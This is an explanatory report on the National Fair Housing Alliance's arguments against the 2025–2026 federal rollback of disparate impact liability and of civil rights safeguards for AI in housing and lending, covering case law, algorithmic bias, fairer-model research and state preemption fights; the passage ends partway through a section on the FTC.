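# The National Fair Housing Alliance's response to the federal rollback of disparate impact and AI policy since 2025

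## What is disparate impact, and what did the 2025 orders change?

The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA), founded in 1988 and based in Washington, is a US civil rights organization that works against discrimination in housing and lending. Its home page, *Fair Housing*, lists more than 200 members, which are private nonprofit groups and state and local civil rights agencies. NFHA investigates real estate companies, lenders and online platforms, and often sues them. Its *Enforcement* page lists a $53 million settlement with the mortgage company Fannie Mae over homes it owned in Black and Latino neighborhoods, a $4 million settlement with the real estate company Redfin, and a settlement that changed Facebook's advertising platform. The Facebook case led NFHA to set up its Responsible AI Lab (RAIL), a group of researchers and engineers led by the AI scientist Michael Akinwumi. According to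 the *Responsible AI Lab* page, the group studies whether automated housing and lending systems are fair, private, explainable and reliable, and when a human should decide instead.

Two presidential orders in 2025 affected this work. On January 20, President Trump revoked the Biden administration's executive order on AI. On April 23, he signed Executive Order 14281, which directs federal agencies to stop prioritizing a form of civil rights liability called disparate impact.

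### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Disparate impact is liability, without proof of intent, for a neutral-looking practice that disproportionately harms a protected group and lacks adequate justification. Lawyers also call it discriminatory effects, or the effects test. Disparate treatment, by contrast, is intentional discrimination, such as a landlord turning a family away because it is Black. In housing, the protected characteristics are race, color, religion, sex, disability, familial status and national origin.

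The Redfin dispute is a simple example of disparate impact. NFHA and nine other groups sued Redfin over its minimum home price, which they called a form of redlining, the old practice of denying service to minority neighborhoods. A minimum price doesn't mention race, but it can exclude far more homes in Black neighborhoods than in white ones.

The same facts can support claims of both disparate impact and intentional discrimination. In the Fannie Mae case, the court upheld the disparate impact claim in March 2018 and held in August 2019 that the allegations, if true, also amounted to intentional discrimination, according to National Mortgage Professional's *Fannie Mae Settles Fair Housing Lawsuit for $53M*.

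A gap in outcomes is not enough to win. The US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) administers the Fair Housing Act, the 1968 law against discrimination in selling, renting and financing homes. In its rule on the subject, HUD (2023) set out a test with three steps:

1. The plaintiff proves that a practice caused a discriminatory effect, or predictably will.
2. The defendant proves that the practice is necessary to a substantial, legitimate, nondiscriminatory interest.
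3. The plaintiff can still win by proving that a different practice would serve the same interest with a smaller disparity. This is the less discriminatory alternative.

In a challenge to a price floor, the plaintiffs would first compare how many homes fall below the floor in white neighborhoods and in neighborhoods of color. The company might answer that commissions on cheap homes do not cover an agent's time. The plaintiffs might then propose a flat minimum fee, which would cover that cost without excluding anyone. Redfin settled, so no court went through these steps.

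### The legal footing

Disparate impact comes from employment law. *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971) concerned a power company that required a high school diploma and passing scores on aptitude tests for its better jobs. These requirements excluded Black workers at a much higher rate than white workers, and the company could not show that they were related to the work. The Supreme Court held that Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids such barriers regardless of the employer's motive. An employer can defend a requirement by showing that it has a real relationship to job performance.

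Lower courts began applying the reasoning to housing in 1974. By 2013, when HUD issued its first rule on the subject, every federal appeals court that had ruled on the question had accepted disparate impact under the Fair Housing Act. The rule put the three steps into regulation and recognized a second kind of discriminatory effect, in which a practice creates or perpetuates segregation.

In 2015, the Supreme Court held by five votes to four in *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* that the Fair Housing Act covers disparate impact. A Dallas nonprofit had argued that Texas steered tax credits for low-income housing toward Black neighborhoods and away from white suburbs. The majority relied largely on the statute's ban on acts that "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race, which it read as referring to results. The Court declined to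 say which burdens of proof should apply, but it did limit these claims. Housing authorities and developers must have room to explain the valid interest behind a policy, and a claim that rests on statistics fails unless the plaintiff can point to the policy that caused the disparity. The Court also said the law is meant to remove "artificial, arbitrary, and unnecessary barriers," a phrase from *Griggs*, and to leave valid policies in place. The nonprofit lost under these limits when the case went back to the trial court.

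How those limits apply to HUD's test has been in dispute ever since. In 2020, during the first Trump administration, HUD rewrote its rule, saying the changes brought it into line with *Inclusive Communities*. Before seeing any of the defendant's records, plaintiffs would have had to allege facts showing that a policy was arbitrary, artificial and unnecessary. At the third step, their alternative would have had to work equally well without materially greater cost. Defendants would also have gained new defenses, including one for practices meant to predict an outcome, such as using a credit or tenant screening model. Three sets of plaintiffs, including NFHA, sued. A federal court in Massachusetts blocked the rule before it took effect, finding that the changes risked "effectively neutering" disparate impact. HUD reinstated the 2013 rule in 2023.

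Disparate impact claims have weaker legal support in credit law than in housing law. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 (ECOA) forbids creditors to discriminate against applicants "on the basis of" race, sex and other characteristics. It has no catch-all like "otherwise make unavailable," and the Supreme Court has never ruled on whether it covers disparate impact. Best and Hayes (2025), *Executive Order on Disparate Impact*, an explainer by two lawyers at Relman Colfax, a firm that has represented NFHA, sets out the case that it does. The argument relies on the legislative history, lower court decisions, and Regulation B, the federal rule that implements ECOA, which since 1977 has included a statement that Congress intended an effects test modeled on *Griggs*.

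ECOA's wording also offers an argument for disparate impact liability. In *Inclusive Communities*, the Court relied partly on the word "discriminate" in the Fair Housing Act's section on real estate loans, and ECOA uses the same verb. The argument seems respectable, but no Supreme Court decision has adopted it. Such liability under ECOA therefore depends heavily on Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) can rewrite, and did in 2026. A mortgage applicant can invoke both statutes, while someone seeking a car loan or a credit card has only ECOA.

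### The Biden AI order and its revocation

Order 14110, which the White House (2023) issued in October 2023, covered housing and lending in a few short paragraphs. It required HUD to issue guidance within 180 days on tenant screening systems that use criminal, eviction and credit records, and on digital platforms whose algorithms decide who sees a housing ad. It only encouraged the CFPB and the Federal Housing Finance Agency, which oversees Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, to consider requiring the companies they regulate to check underwriting models for bias and reduce bias in automated appraisals. The order also called for minimum safeguards on the government's own AI systems that affect people's rights, including, where appropriate, steps to assess and mitigate disparate impacts.

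HUD released both guidance documents on May 2, 2024. In its announcement, HUD (2024) stressed that the Fair Housing Act applies to screening companies and advertising platforms when an algorithm does the screening or advertising. In its January 19, 2025 statement, *The National Fair Housing Alliance Celebrates Tremendous Progress in Advancing Equitable Opportunities* (2025), NFHA counted the AI order among the administration's achievements.

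Trump revoked the order the next day, as one of 78 items listed in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). Three days later, the White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) required officials to review everything agencies had done under the Biden order. Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind anything that hindered American "global AI dominance." The order also gave the White House budget office 60 days to revise its memoranda on the government's own use of AI.

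Order 14110's instructions ended immediately, and the work already done under them came up for review. Lenders' duties under the Fair Housing Act and ECOA did not change, because the order had created none. It had only encouraged lenders, so the effect of its rollback on them is hard to measure.

HUD later withdrew at least some of its guidance. Its *Notification of Withdrawal of Fair Housing and Equal Opportunity Guidance Documents* (2026) lists eight documents withdrawn as of September 17, 2025, including the digital advertising guidance but not the tenant screening guidance. HUD cited two deregulation orders and did not mention Order 14281, although the notice's line about "equality of opportunity, not equality of outcome" closely resembles that order's first paragraph. The legal publication Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor reported that the September withdrawals also included a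 2016 memorandum on how to prove disparate impact after *Inclusive Communities*.

### Order 14281, provision by provision

The White House's order *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (2025) opens by arguing that disparate impact creates a "near insurmountable presumption of unlawful discrimination" wherever outcomes differ between groups. It says businesses then have to consider race and balance their numbers to avoid lawsuits, which amounts to "mandating, rather than proscribing, discrimination" and violates the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. The White House's accompanying fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Landmark Order to Restore Equality of Opportunity* (2025), makes the same argument. The order's practical examples are all about hiring.

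Best and Hayes reply that this misdescribes the law, because a practice that serves a legitimate need and has no less discriminatory alternative is lawful no matter how large the disparity. They are right about this, and the outcome of the Texas suit is hard to reconcile with an insurmountable presumption.

The worry that cautious companies will adopt numerical quotas is more serious, and the *Inclusive Communities* majority shared it. The justices warned that liability based on statistics alone could push defendants toward quotas and raise serious constitutional questions, and they limited disparate impact claims to address both problems. Justice Antonin Scalia had written in 2009 that the Court would sooner or later have to face the conflict between disparate impact and equal protection. Best and Hayes call the constitutional objection a "fringe legal theory," which is too dismissive, though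 they are correct that no court has ever adopted it.

The operative provisions run as follows.

Section 2 makes it US policy to eliminate disparate impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible." Section 3 revokes presidential approvals from 1966 and 1973 for parts of the Justice Department's rules under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, the title that covers recipients of federal money. Under Section 4, all agencies "shall deprioritize" enforcement of every statute and regulation to the extent that it includes disparate impact.

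Section 5 requires the Attorney General to start repealing or amending the disparate impact parts of every agency's Title VI regulations. The Attorney General also had 30 days to give the President a list of all other federal rules and guidance on disparate impact, with steps for changing them. The list also had to cover state laws.

Section 6 covers existing cases and specifically names housing and credit. It gave HUD, the CFPB, the Federal Trade Commission and other agencies 45 days to evaluate pending proceedings under the Fair Housing Act and ECOA that rely on disparate impact, and to "take appropriate action." It gave all agencies 90 days to do the same with consent judgments and permanent injunctions already in force, so companies that had settled with the government years before might hope to be released from those terms.

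Section 7 directs the Attorney General to determine whether federal law preempts (displaces) state laws that impose disparate impact liability, or whether those laws have constitutional defects, but the order itself does not preempt any state law.

### What an order can and cannot do

A president can tell agencies which cases to bring, which to drop and which rules to reconsider. This is considerable power, because an agency can stop investigating without a court's permission. But an executive order cannot change the Fair Housing Act, which Congress wrote, or the Supreme Court's interpretation of it. Section 9 of the order reflects this limit in standard language requiring agencies to carry out the order "consistent with applicable law." To change a regulation, an agency has to go through rulemaking and then defend the result under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts set aside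 federal rules that are unlawful, unreasoned or improperly made. HUD began that process for its own rule in 2026.

Best and Hayes add that courts will give new agency readings of the statutes less weight than they once did, because *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) told judges to stop deferring to agencies on what statutes mean. This helps NFHA somewhat in housing, where the Supreme Court has already ruled on disparate impact, but it also weakens the old Regulation B in credit cases.

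Private suits continue. The Fair Housing Act gives victims two years to go to court, and HUD's withdrawal notice restates this. Private groups already process most housing discrimination complaints, handling 74.12 percent in 2024 compared with 4.85 percent for HUD, according to NFHA's *2025 Fair Housing Trends Report* (2025). These figures cover complaints of every type, and more than half of the complaints in the following year's count concerned disability, so the figures are weak evidence of who brings disparate impact cases.

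The private groups also depend on federal grants. According to NFHA's *2026 Fair Housing Trends Report* (2026), some groups closed temporarily and most reduced their services because of the administration's attempts to cut that money. Complaints handled by these groups and the Justice Department fell from 24,001 in 2024 to 20,805 in 2025. NFHA does not read the drop as a sign that discrimination decreased.

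Many states can also keep enforcing their own antidiscrimination laws, some of which expressly allow disparate impact claims. Best and Hayes think the preemption theory is weak because federal law rarely displaces state laws that offer more protection. In September 2026, fourteen state attorneys general said in guidance that federal and state civil rights protections remain enforceable and that they would enforce them. NFHA (2026) applauded the guidance.

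Title VI is an exception to much of this, and the order had an early effect there. Unlike regulations under the Fair Housing Act and ECOA, Title VI regulations need the President's approval to take effect. Best and Hayes doubt that a president can withdraw an approval given decades ago. The regulations were also weaker because, since *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), only the government can enforce their disparate impact provisions; private individuals cannot sue. In December 2025 the Justice Department repealed those provisions in its own Title VI rules without first asking for public comment. The Education Department rescinded its disparate impact rule in July 2026 (ABC News, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026). Neither repeal changes the Fair Housing Act, but if a recipient of federal money is covered only by Title VI, private plaintiffs cannot bring disparate impact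 claims after the agency drops its rule.

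## Why does NFHA say biased algorithms cannot be policed without disparate impact?

NFHA responded to Order 14281 by arguing that a president cannot cancel part of a statute. On August 1, 2025, NFHA (2025) and more than 30 other signatories, including the National Association of Mortgage Brokers and the City of Philadelphia, wrote to HUD Secretary Scott Turner. ProPublica had reported that HUD was preparing to close seven major discrimination cases, and that an internal memo cited the order as the reason. In three of those cases, HUD had already determined that state and local governments had concentrated environmental hazards and increased segregation in neighborhoods of color. The signatories wrote that the order "cannot and does not override the statute," and that under the Fair Housing Act the Secretary "shall" investigate complaints, whatever their legal theory. They pointed out that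 the complaints also alleged intentional discrimination, so HUD would be dropping claims that the order did not cover.

NFHA said little about algorithms at first when defending disparate impact. In August, it listed them among the problems that disparate impact had helped to fix. Its September 9 letter to HUD and the White House budget office (NFHA, 2025) had one sentence on them, about landlords and lenders who use "black-box artificial intelligence" to screen tenants and set prices. NFHA's November tracker, *Project 2025 and the Administration's Actions* (2025), lists the disparate impact order and the loss of the Biden AI framework under separate headings.

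NFHA (2026) and its allies made the full argument on February 13, 2026, in a comment on HUD's proposal to repeal its disparate impact rule. They argue that a model can carry old discrimination forward without anyone intending it. Applicants can't see how the model works, so they can rarely prove intent. They can compare outcomes and look for a better model, but only disparate impact law gives them a claim on that basis. NFHA therefore calls disparate impact "frequently the only viable mechanism" against such bias, though not always.

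### How a model picks up old discrimination

A developer builds a scoring model by having a program find the combination of inputs that best predicts the outcomes of thousands of old applications. Deleting race from the inputs does little if other inputs, called proxies, carry much of the same information, as a postal code does in a segregated city.

NFHA's main example is subprime lending. Lenders steered some borrowers of color into risky, expensive mortgages even though their credit scores should have qualified them for ordinary ones. Many of the loans were so badly designed that the borrowers defaulted. A developer may fit a model to those records without knowing about the steering. The model will then treat subprime or payday borrowing as a sign of risk, and the next person with such a history will pay more, even if they never missed a payment.

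There is good evidence that models can behave this way, though the clearest cases in NFHA's letter come from outside housing. Amazon built a résumé-screening model from ten years of applications in a field with few women, and the model marked down résumés that suggested the applicant was a woman. A UnitedHealth company built a model that used medical spending to measure sickness. Black patients' care cost about $1,800 less each year than that of equally ill white patients, so the model rated Black patients as healthier than they were.

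The housing evidence in the letter is less direct. NFHA writes that algorithmic systems overcharge Black and Latino mortgage borrowers by $765 million a year. The study it cites, by Robert Bartlett and three co-authors, estimated that sum for mortgage lenders generally, including those that deal with borrowers face to face, so the figure is evidence of unequal pricing but only partly of biased algorithms.

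The health model and the subprime example also call for different remedies. Spending was a poor measure of illness, and a better measure would have made the model fairer and more accurate. But payday borrowing may predict default, partly because of past discrimination. Removing it could make a lender's model less accurate, and disparate impact law doesn't necessarily require the lender to remove it.

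### Why intent is hard to prove

Rejected applicants usually learn little about how the company reached its decision. The vendor treats its formula as a trade secret, and the landlord who buys the score may not understand it. NFHA concludes that discriminatory intent is "difficult or impossible to prove" in these conditions.

"Impossible" is an overstatement, because some biased algorithms can be challenged without disparate impact. During a lawsuit, a judge can make a company disclose its model under a confidentiality order, and emails might show that a developer chose an input because it correlated with race. Choosing it for that reason would be disparate treatment, even if the input looked neutral.

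The stronger argument is that in many cases nobody intended to discriminate. A developer may just be trying to predict unpaid rent, and the company could publish every line of the model and still produce a large racial gap. NFHA's case therefore depends less on secrecy than its wording suggests.

Secrecy is also an obstacle to disparate impact claims. A rejected rental applicant doesn't know how many other people were rejected because of their scores, or what race those people were. Most mortgage lenders must report applicants' race and the outcome of each application under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act, so outsiders can at least spot racial gaps in lending decisions. Private landlords file no comparable reports, so plaintiffs in a tenant-screening case need the screening company's records or tests of their own. Disparate impact claims, the remedy NFHA supports, are therefore easier to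 use in mortgage lending than in renting.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a landlord uses a scoring model to screen 1,000 white and 1,000 Black applicants. A second model predicts unpaid rent equally well, and neither model uses race.

| Invented figures | White applicants approved | Black applicants approved | Gap | Black rate divided by white rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current score | 60% | 36% | 24 points | 0.60 |
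| Second model | 58% | 48% | 10 points | 0.83 |

Under HUD's three-step test, the plaintiffs must first prove that the score causes the gap. They can point to a specific policy, as *Inclusive Communities* requires, and to approval rates of 60 and 36 percent. The Fair Housing Act sets no numerical threshold, but federal employment agencies adopted a rule of thumb in 1978 that treats a ratio below four-fifths as evidence of adverse impact. The ratio here is 0.60. The landlord may answer that the score isn't the cause, for instance because an income requirement would have excluded the same people.

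If the plaintiffs succeed at the first step, the landlord must prove that the score is necessary to a substantial, legitimate interest. Collecting rent is such an interest, but the landlord still needs evidence about this particular score, such as records showing that tenants with low scores missed more payments. A landlord who has only the vendor's assurance could lose at this step, before the court considers an alternative model.

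If the records are good, the plaintiffs have to prove that another practice would serve the same interest with a smaller disparity, and they produce the second model. It approves 20 fewer white applicants and 120 more Black applicants, and predicts who will pay at least as well. The landlord should lose, although the second model still leaves a gap of ten points. If the plaintiffs can't find a better model, the landlord wins and the gap stays at 24 points.

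Under an intent-only rule, the court would ask why the landlord and the vendor chose the score. If they chose it to predict unpaid rent, the claim would fail, and the second model would not save it by itself. The plaintiffs could try to use that model as circumstantial evidence, arguing that a landlord who knew of an equally good and fairer model and refused it must have wanted the disparity. But knowing about a harmful effect is different from intending it. In *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979), a constitutional case about job preferences for veterans, the Supreme Court held that a challenger must show that the state acted "because of" the harm to women, not merely "in spite of" it.

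NFHA's logic holds up here. For a disparity that nobody intended and somebody could cheaply reduce, disparate treatment law has no remedy.

### Do fairer models exist?

The example assumed a second model that was just as accurate and much fairer. If such models are rare, the third step is of little use to plaintiffs. RAIL has worked on whether they are rare.

RAIL's November 2025 paper, *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, concerns what researchers call model multiplicity, which means that several models can perform about equally well and still differ in fairness. For example, two screening models might be equally accurate overall, each misclassifying 100 of 1,000 applicants, while most of one model's errors involve Black applicants who would have paid.

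The paper tests what NFHA's lab calls a horizontal search for less discriminatory algorithms. The developer compares fairness across model families, which are broad types of algorithm such as regression formulas and decision trees, rather than repeatedly adjusting one model. RAIL describes the method as lightweight enough for organizations with limited resources. It also argues that fairness is not a purely mathematical property with one best answer, because the right choice depends on the task and the people it affects, and because regulation, priorities and budgets limit how much a company can experiment.

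This helps NFHA's case because it makes the search for alternatives look like ordinary model selection, which developers do anyway. But even an easy search can find nothing. Whether a fairer model of equal accuracy exists depends on the data, and a company has to look to find out. RAIL also describes less discriminatory algorithms as "in many cases a civil rights obligation," which is stronger than HUD's rule. Under that rule, the plaintiff has to prove that a less discriminatory alternative exists, and a company isn't liable just for failing to search.

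In an earlier study in 2024, NFHA and FairPlay AI, a company that sells fairness software to lenders, applied distribution matching to mortgage models. This technique brings the spread of outcomes for different groups closer together. It cut disparities for protected groups such as Black and Hispanic borrowers by up to 13 percent in underwriting and up to 20 percent in pricing, without making the models less accurate. NFHA calls the findings preliminary, notes limits in the data, and recommends repeating the work with a richer dataset.

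These are modest upper limits. A 13 percent cut would shrink a ten-point gap to 8.7 points. In the invented example, the gap fell by more than half, a much larger reduction than any in this study. The study supports the claim that some disparity can be avoided without losing accuracy, but it gives no reason to expect that most of it can be.

NFHA's most striking real case is Loan Prospector, an automated underwriting system that Freddie Mac introduced in the 1990s. According to the February 2026 letter, the system approved 23 percent of Black borrowers in 1995 and 54 percent in 2000, while also becoming better at predicting risk. Fannie Mae's early criteria counted steady mortgage payments in an applicant's favor but not steady rent payments, which gave an advantage to people who had already owned a home. Fannie Mae later let lenders count rent.

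NFHA credits disparate impact and the prospect of federal scrutiny for these changes. That may be partly right, but Congress had also set affordable housing goals for both companies in 1992, which encouraged the same changes. The pool of applicants may have changed too. The Freddie Mac figures are good evidence that a model can become more inclusive and more accurate at once, but they don't show as clearly that disparate impact law was the reason.

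### The objection about quotas and merit

Legal scholars have also made the order's charge that disparate impact forces companies to discriminate, according to *Trump chips away at “disparate impact” policy, precursor to CRT* in the Christian news magazine WORLD. In January 2026, HUD took up the order's other charge, arguing that its own rule "imposed a presumption of unlawful discrimination" whenever outcomes varied between groups, according to Homes for the Homeless' *HUD Moves to Eliminate Disparate Impact Rule*.

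A good version of this argument can be made without misstating the three steps. Average income, savings and credit history differ between racial groups in the United States, so almost any accurate measure of financial risk will produce a gap. A score makes the plaintiff's first step easier because it is a single policy that applies to everyone. The landlord then has to hire expensive experts to defend a model somebody else built, before a judge who may not understand it. Many landlords would settle, or would choose whichever score produces the most equal results across racial groups, whether or not it is accurate. Worse predictions would hurt owners and tenants who pay their rent. On this view, applicants should be judged on how likely they are to pay, regardless of the totals for each racial group.

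NFHA replies, as Best and Hayes did, that the three-step test contains no presumption. It adds that HUD cited only the executive order for its claim and nothing from its decades of handling complaints. It also argues that disparate impact can support selection on merit. A full-time job requirement excludes some disabled renters who can afford the rent, so a landlord who replaces it with an income requirement judges applicants more accurately.

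NFHA's reply refutes the presumption but doesn't resolve the practical worry about settlements, since a defendant with a winning case may still be unable to afford to defend it. The National Association of Realtors (2025) reports that "few disparate impact claims are filed against housing providers," so it is hard to believe that landlords constantly fear them. But lawsuits would also be rare if companies were changing their practices to avoid them, and NFHA writes that the threat of enforcement has changed the way much of the industry builds its models. The two sides therefore agree that the law changes behavior, but disagree about whether companies respond by finding better models or by evening out the numbers across groups.

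NFHA has more evidence on that question, at least in housing. Besides Freddie Mac, it cites lenders who refused to finance row houses because of appraisal fraud in a few places. The policy excluded many qualified borrowers, disproportionately Black, and lenders kept it after the fraud had been addressed. They dropped it when they faced disparate impact complaints at HUD. The order includes no comparable housing case of a lender or landlord adopting a quota. However, NFHA chose its own examples, and companies have little reason to publicize a quota.

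The charge of racial balancing is harder to dismiss for algorithms than NFHA suggests. The law already forbids the crudest kind of balancing, since a landlord who set a lower passing score for Black applicants would be committing disparate treatment. But a developer who searches for a less discriminatory model has to measure results by race and let them influence which model to use. NFHA writes that companies find more qualified customers this way "without regard to borrowers' protected characteristics," but that can be true only of the finished model, because the search takes race into account.

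The Supreme Court considered a similar problem in employment law in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). It ruled against the city of New Haven for throwing out the results of a firefighters' promotion exam after too few minority candidates had scored high enough. The Court said the city needed strong evidence that using the results would have made it liable for disparate impact. It also said that, before giving a test, an employer may consider how to design it so that people of all races have a fair opportunity. By analogy, a landlord who compares models before adopting one is in a safer position than one who switches after seeing who failed, though *Ricci* is not a housing precedent.

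NFHA also accuses the administration of treating proxies inconsistently. In *NFHA Denounces HUD’s Latest Attack on Fair Housing Discrimination Enforcement Tool*, NFHA president Lisa Rice objects that Attorney General Pam Bondi treats programs for first-generation beneficiaries as discriminatory because "first-generation" might be a proxy for race. Rice argues that if proxies matter there, they should also matter when they exclude people of color. The administration can answer that using a proxy is intentional discrimination only if the proxy was chosen on purpose. But it would then have to show that the programs' designers chose the category because of race, which requires more than showing that the category might track race.

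The complaint that the law penalizes accuracy is strongest when the fairer model is slightly less accurate. If two models are equally accurate, a company loses nothing by choosing the fairer one. The test in HUD's 2023 rule is only whether another practice "could" serve the defendant's interests, and the rule doesn't specify how much accuracy or money a company must give up. The blocked 2020 rule would have settled that question in defendants' favor. Payday borrowing is one of the uncertain cases. If it predicts default better than any alternative, the lender may well be allowed to use it, and the effects of past steering will continue. Disparate impact law covers unnecessary disparities, so it is a weaker remedy for historical discrimination than some of NFHA's examples suggest.

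### What would happen without it

NFHA predicts that repealing HUD's rule, on top of HUD's refusal to enforce the law, would invite "unseen, technology-enabled discrimination." This prediction is the least tested part of its argument. Private parties can still sue, and NFHA wrote in September 2025 that many companies planned to keep complying with the disparate impact standard. If those companies do, their models may change little.

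There is reason to expect some effect. HUD has barred private fair housing groups from using its grant money to bring disparate impact claims, and has told the state and local agencies it funds not to issue findings based on disparate impact. Looking for a fairer model takes staff time, and a company that expects no challenge has less reason to do it. Any decline would be gradual and hard to detect, particularly in tenant screening, where outsiders have little data.

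NFHA's argument is also about current law. A legislature could require companies to test their models for bias and disclose the results, which would expose some of the same disparities before anyone had to sue.

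## What has NFHA said and asked for on federal and state AI policy?

In its policy priorities for 2025 and 2026, NFHA (2025) asked Congress for a law that would require impact assessments before and after an AI system goes into use, let people appeal an automated decision to a human, and allow them to sue. It has had little chance to pursue that agenda. Most of its later statements on AI respond to actions by the White House or a federal agency.

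### The revoked AI order

*The National Fair Housing Alliance Expresses Profound Disappointment with Initial Executive Orders* (2025), NFHA's first statement after the inauguration, was dated January 21 and was mainly about diversity programs. Executive vice president Nikitra Bailey did not mention AI in it, but Akinwumi, NFHA's chief AI officer, added a separate statement calling the loss of the Biden AI policy "very troubling." NFHA's *Elimination of Federal Diversity, Equity and Inclusion Programs Threatens Economic Stability* (2025), issued the next day, covered only diversity programs.

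NFHA's February 2025 slide deck, *Trump Administration Attacks Vulnerable Communities and Undermines Fair Housing*, includes a page titled "Dismantling the civil rights framework for AI." In the deck, NFHA also warned about proposals in Project 2025, the Heritage Foundation's plan for a conservative administration. One proposal was to end the government's use of disparate impact, which Trump ordered two months later.

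NFHA has since overstated the effect of revoking the Biden order. In its February 2026 list, *The Trump Administration’s Actions That Are Worsening the Fair and Affordable Housing*, NFHA wrote that AI systems could now "experiment on the people of America" without an auditing framework, but the Biden order never required private landlords or lenders to audit anything.

### The AI Action Plan and "woke AI"

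Trump's replacement order called for an AI Action Plan within 180 days, and NFHA at first tried to influence the plan. On March 15, 2025, NFHA (2025) and other civil rights groups sent recommendations to the White House science office, asking for the closest scrutiny of high-risk uses such as tenant screening, credit scoring and automated home valuation. They also asked for independent audits, data on the effects of AI at least once a year, and federal guidelines on how thoroughly a company should search for a less discriminatory algorithm. NFHA's tone was still friendly on April 1, when Akinwumi, in *National Fair Housing Alliance Outlines Key Considerations for OSTP Director Michael Kratsios* (2025), described Trump's call for a golden age of innovation as "an important opportunity."

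The plan came out in July alongside several executive orders. Lisa Rice responded on July 25 in NFHA's *National Fair Housing Alliance President and CEO Lisa Rice Issues Statement* (2025). She commended the parts of the plan on consumer protection, workforce training, competitiveness and energy supply, and urged caution about data centers' use of power and water. She opposed the order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government." That order directs agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, and it treats diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology.

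Rice argued that training data reflects society's discrimination, so developers have to test models for bias and correct them if they want accurate results. The administration's order addressed a different problem, citing an image generator that changed the race of historical figures, which is plainly an error. But a rule against "DEI" could also discourage corrections that make a model more accurate, such as fixing a tenant score that underrates Black applicants. Rice overstated the law, however, in saying that antidiscrimination laws "require" such testing. They forbid discriminatory decisions but impose no general duty to test language models.

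In 2026, the General Services Administration, which buys for the federal government, drafted a contract clause with a similar neutrality requirement. According to NFHA's *Civil Rights Standards are Mandatory in a Federal AI Policy* (2026), NFHA and groups including the American Civil Liberties Union asked the agency to replace it with a concrete civil rights standard. They also objected to letting the government use AI for "any lawful government purpose" and wanted a list of prohibited uses instead.

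Earlier, in September 2025, the science office asked the public which regulations were hindering AI. It suggested that requirements for explainability, human oversight and liability might be "regulatory mismatches." On October 26, NFHA (2025) and more than 30 other groups replied that these requirements were safeguards. Their best evidence was the administration's own memorandum M-25-21, which already required many of the same protections when federal agencies use AI. In NFHA's *Civil Rights Coalition Urges the Office of Science and Technology Policy* (2025), Akinwumi proposed building on that memorandum.

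This is a good argument, because it is hard to claim that human oversight is unworkable for a bank when a federal benefits office has to provide it. The administration could answer that a government may accept limits on how it treats its own citizens without wanting to impose the same costs on every business.

### The order against state AI laws

On December 11, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which created a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose laws the administration considers too burdensome. The order also directed the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to explain how state laws that require changes to accurate AI outputs can conflict with federal law, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Ideological Manipulation*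 (2026). It directed White House advisers to draft legislation preempting state AI laws.

NFHA (2025) said on December 15 that the order would worsen the "fair and affordable housing crisis." AI now affects who can rent an apartment, which homes people see and who gets a mortgage. Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law, and the administration has cut back the agencies that enforce fair housing and consumer protection. NFHA argued that if states also have to stop regulating AI, people will have no protection against biased systems. It called the broadband threat a "shakedown."

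NFHA's argument is reasonable about fairness but weak on affordability, because it didn't explain how the order would raise rents or reduce the number of homes. NFHA also said the order would restrain states from using their fair housing laws. That claim was exaggerated in December, since the order targets AI laws and most state fair housing laws are much older and broader. The FTC's proposal the following summer made the concern more realistic.

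The order attempts to block state AI laws, which Congress had already refused to do. In May 2025, the House passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing those laws as part of a budget bill, and on July 1 the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. NFHA adds that supporters failed to add a moratorium to the annual defense bill, and that a bipartisan group of 40 state attorneys general opposed a moratorium.

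NFHA slightly overstates the significance of the Senate vote. Rice described NFHA as "in lockstep with 99 U.S. Senators," but one of the 99 was Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main backer, who voted to remove it once it was going to fail. The vote shows that the moratorium lacked support in that form, but not that 99 senators want states to regulate AI.

The case for a single national standard is serious. Without one, a company that sells the same credit model across the country could face dozens of definitions of discrimination and audit schedules. Large lenders can pay for that more easily than small ones, and the strictest state may end up setting the rules for everyone. The law firm Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* (2026) summarizes the administration's goal as a "minimally-burdensome" national framework in place of 50 conflicting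 ones.

NFHA partly agrees. It asked for a strong national framework in its October letter, and in April 2026 it complained of a "fractured policy landscape." The disagreement is over whether states should be allowed to add protections beyond those in federal law. The Fair Housing Act allows this, and states have done it for decades. The administration is also trying to remove state rules before Congress has agreed on a replacement, which for now would leave very little protection in place of uneven protection.

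Like Order 14281, Order 14365 can't displace a state law by itself. Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, state law gives way to federal law when Congress says so, when Congress has reserved the whole field for federal law, or when the two conflict. The task force has to persuade a judge that a state law conflicts with an existing statute or violates the Constitution, and it might sometimes succeed. The libertarian Cato Institute, which urged the FTC to use its own powers with restraint, agrees with the administration that state AI laws raise free speech problems.

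### Can correcting for bias be deception?

The FTC responded to the order on July 1, 2026, with a proposed policy statement on the "suppression of accuracy" in AI. The order had given it 90 days (Moriarty, 2026, *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*), so the response was more than three months late. Section 5 of the FTC Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices, and the FTC (2026) reasoned that a company may be deceiving its customers if it distorts a system's outputs to serve an undisclosed ideological goal.

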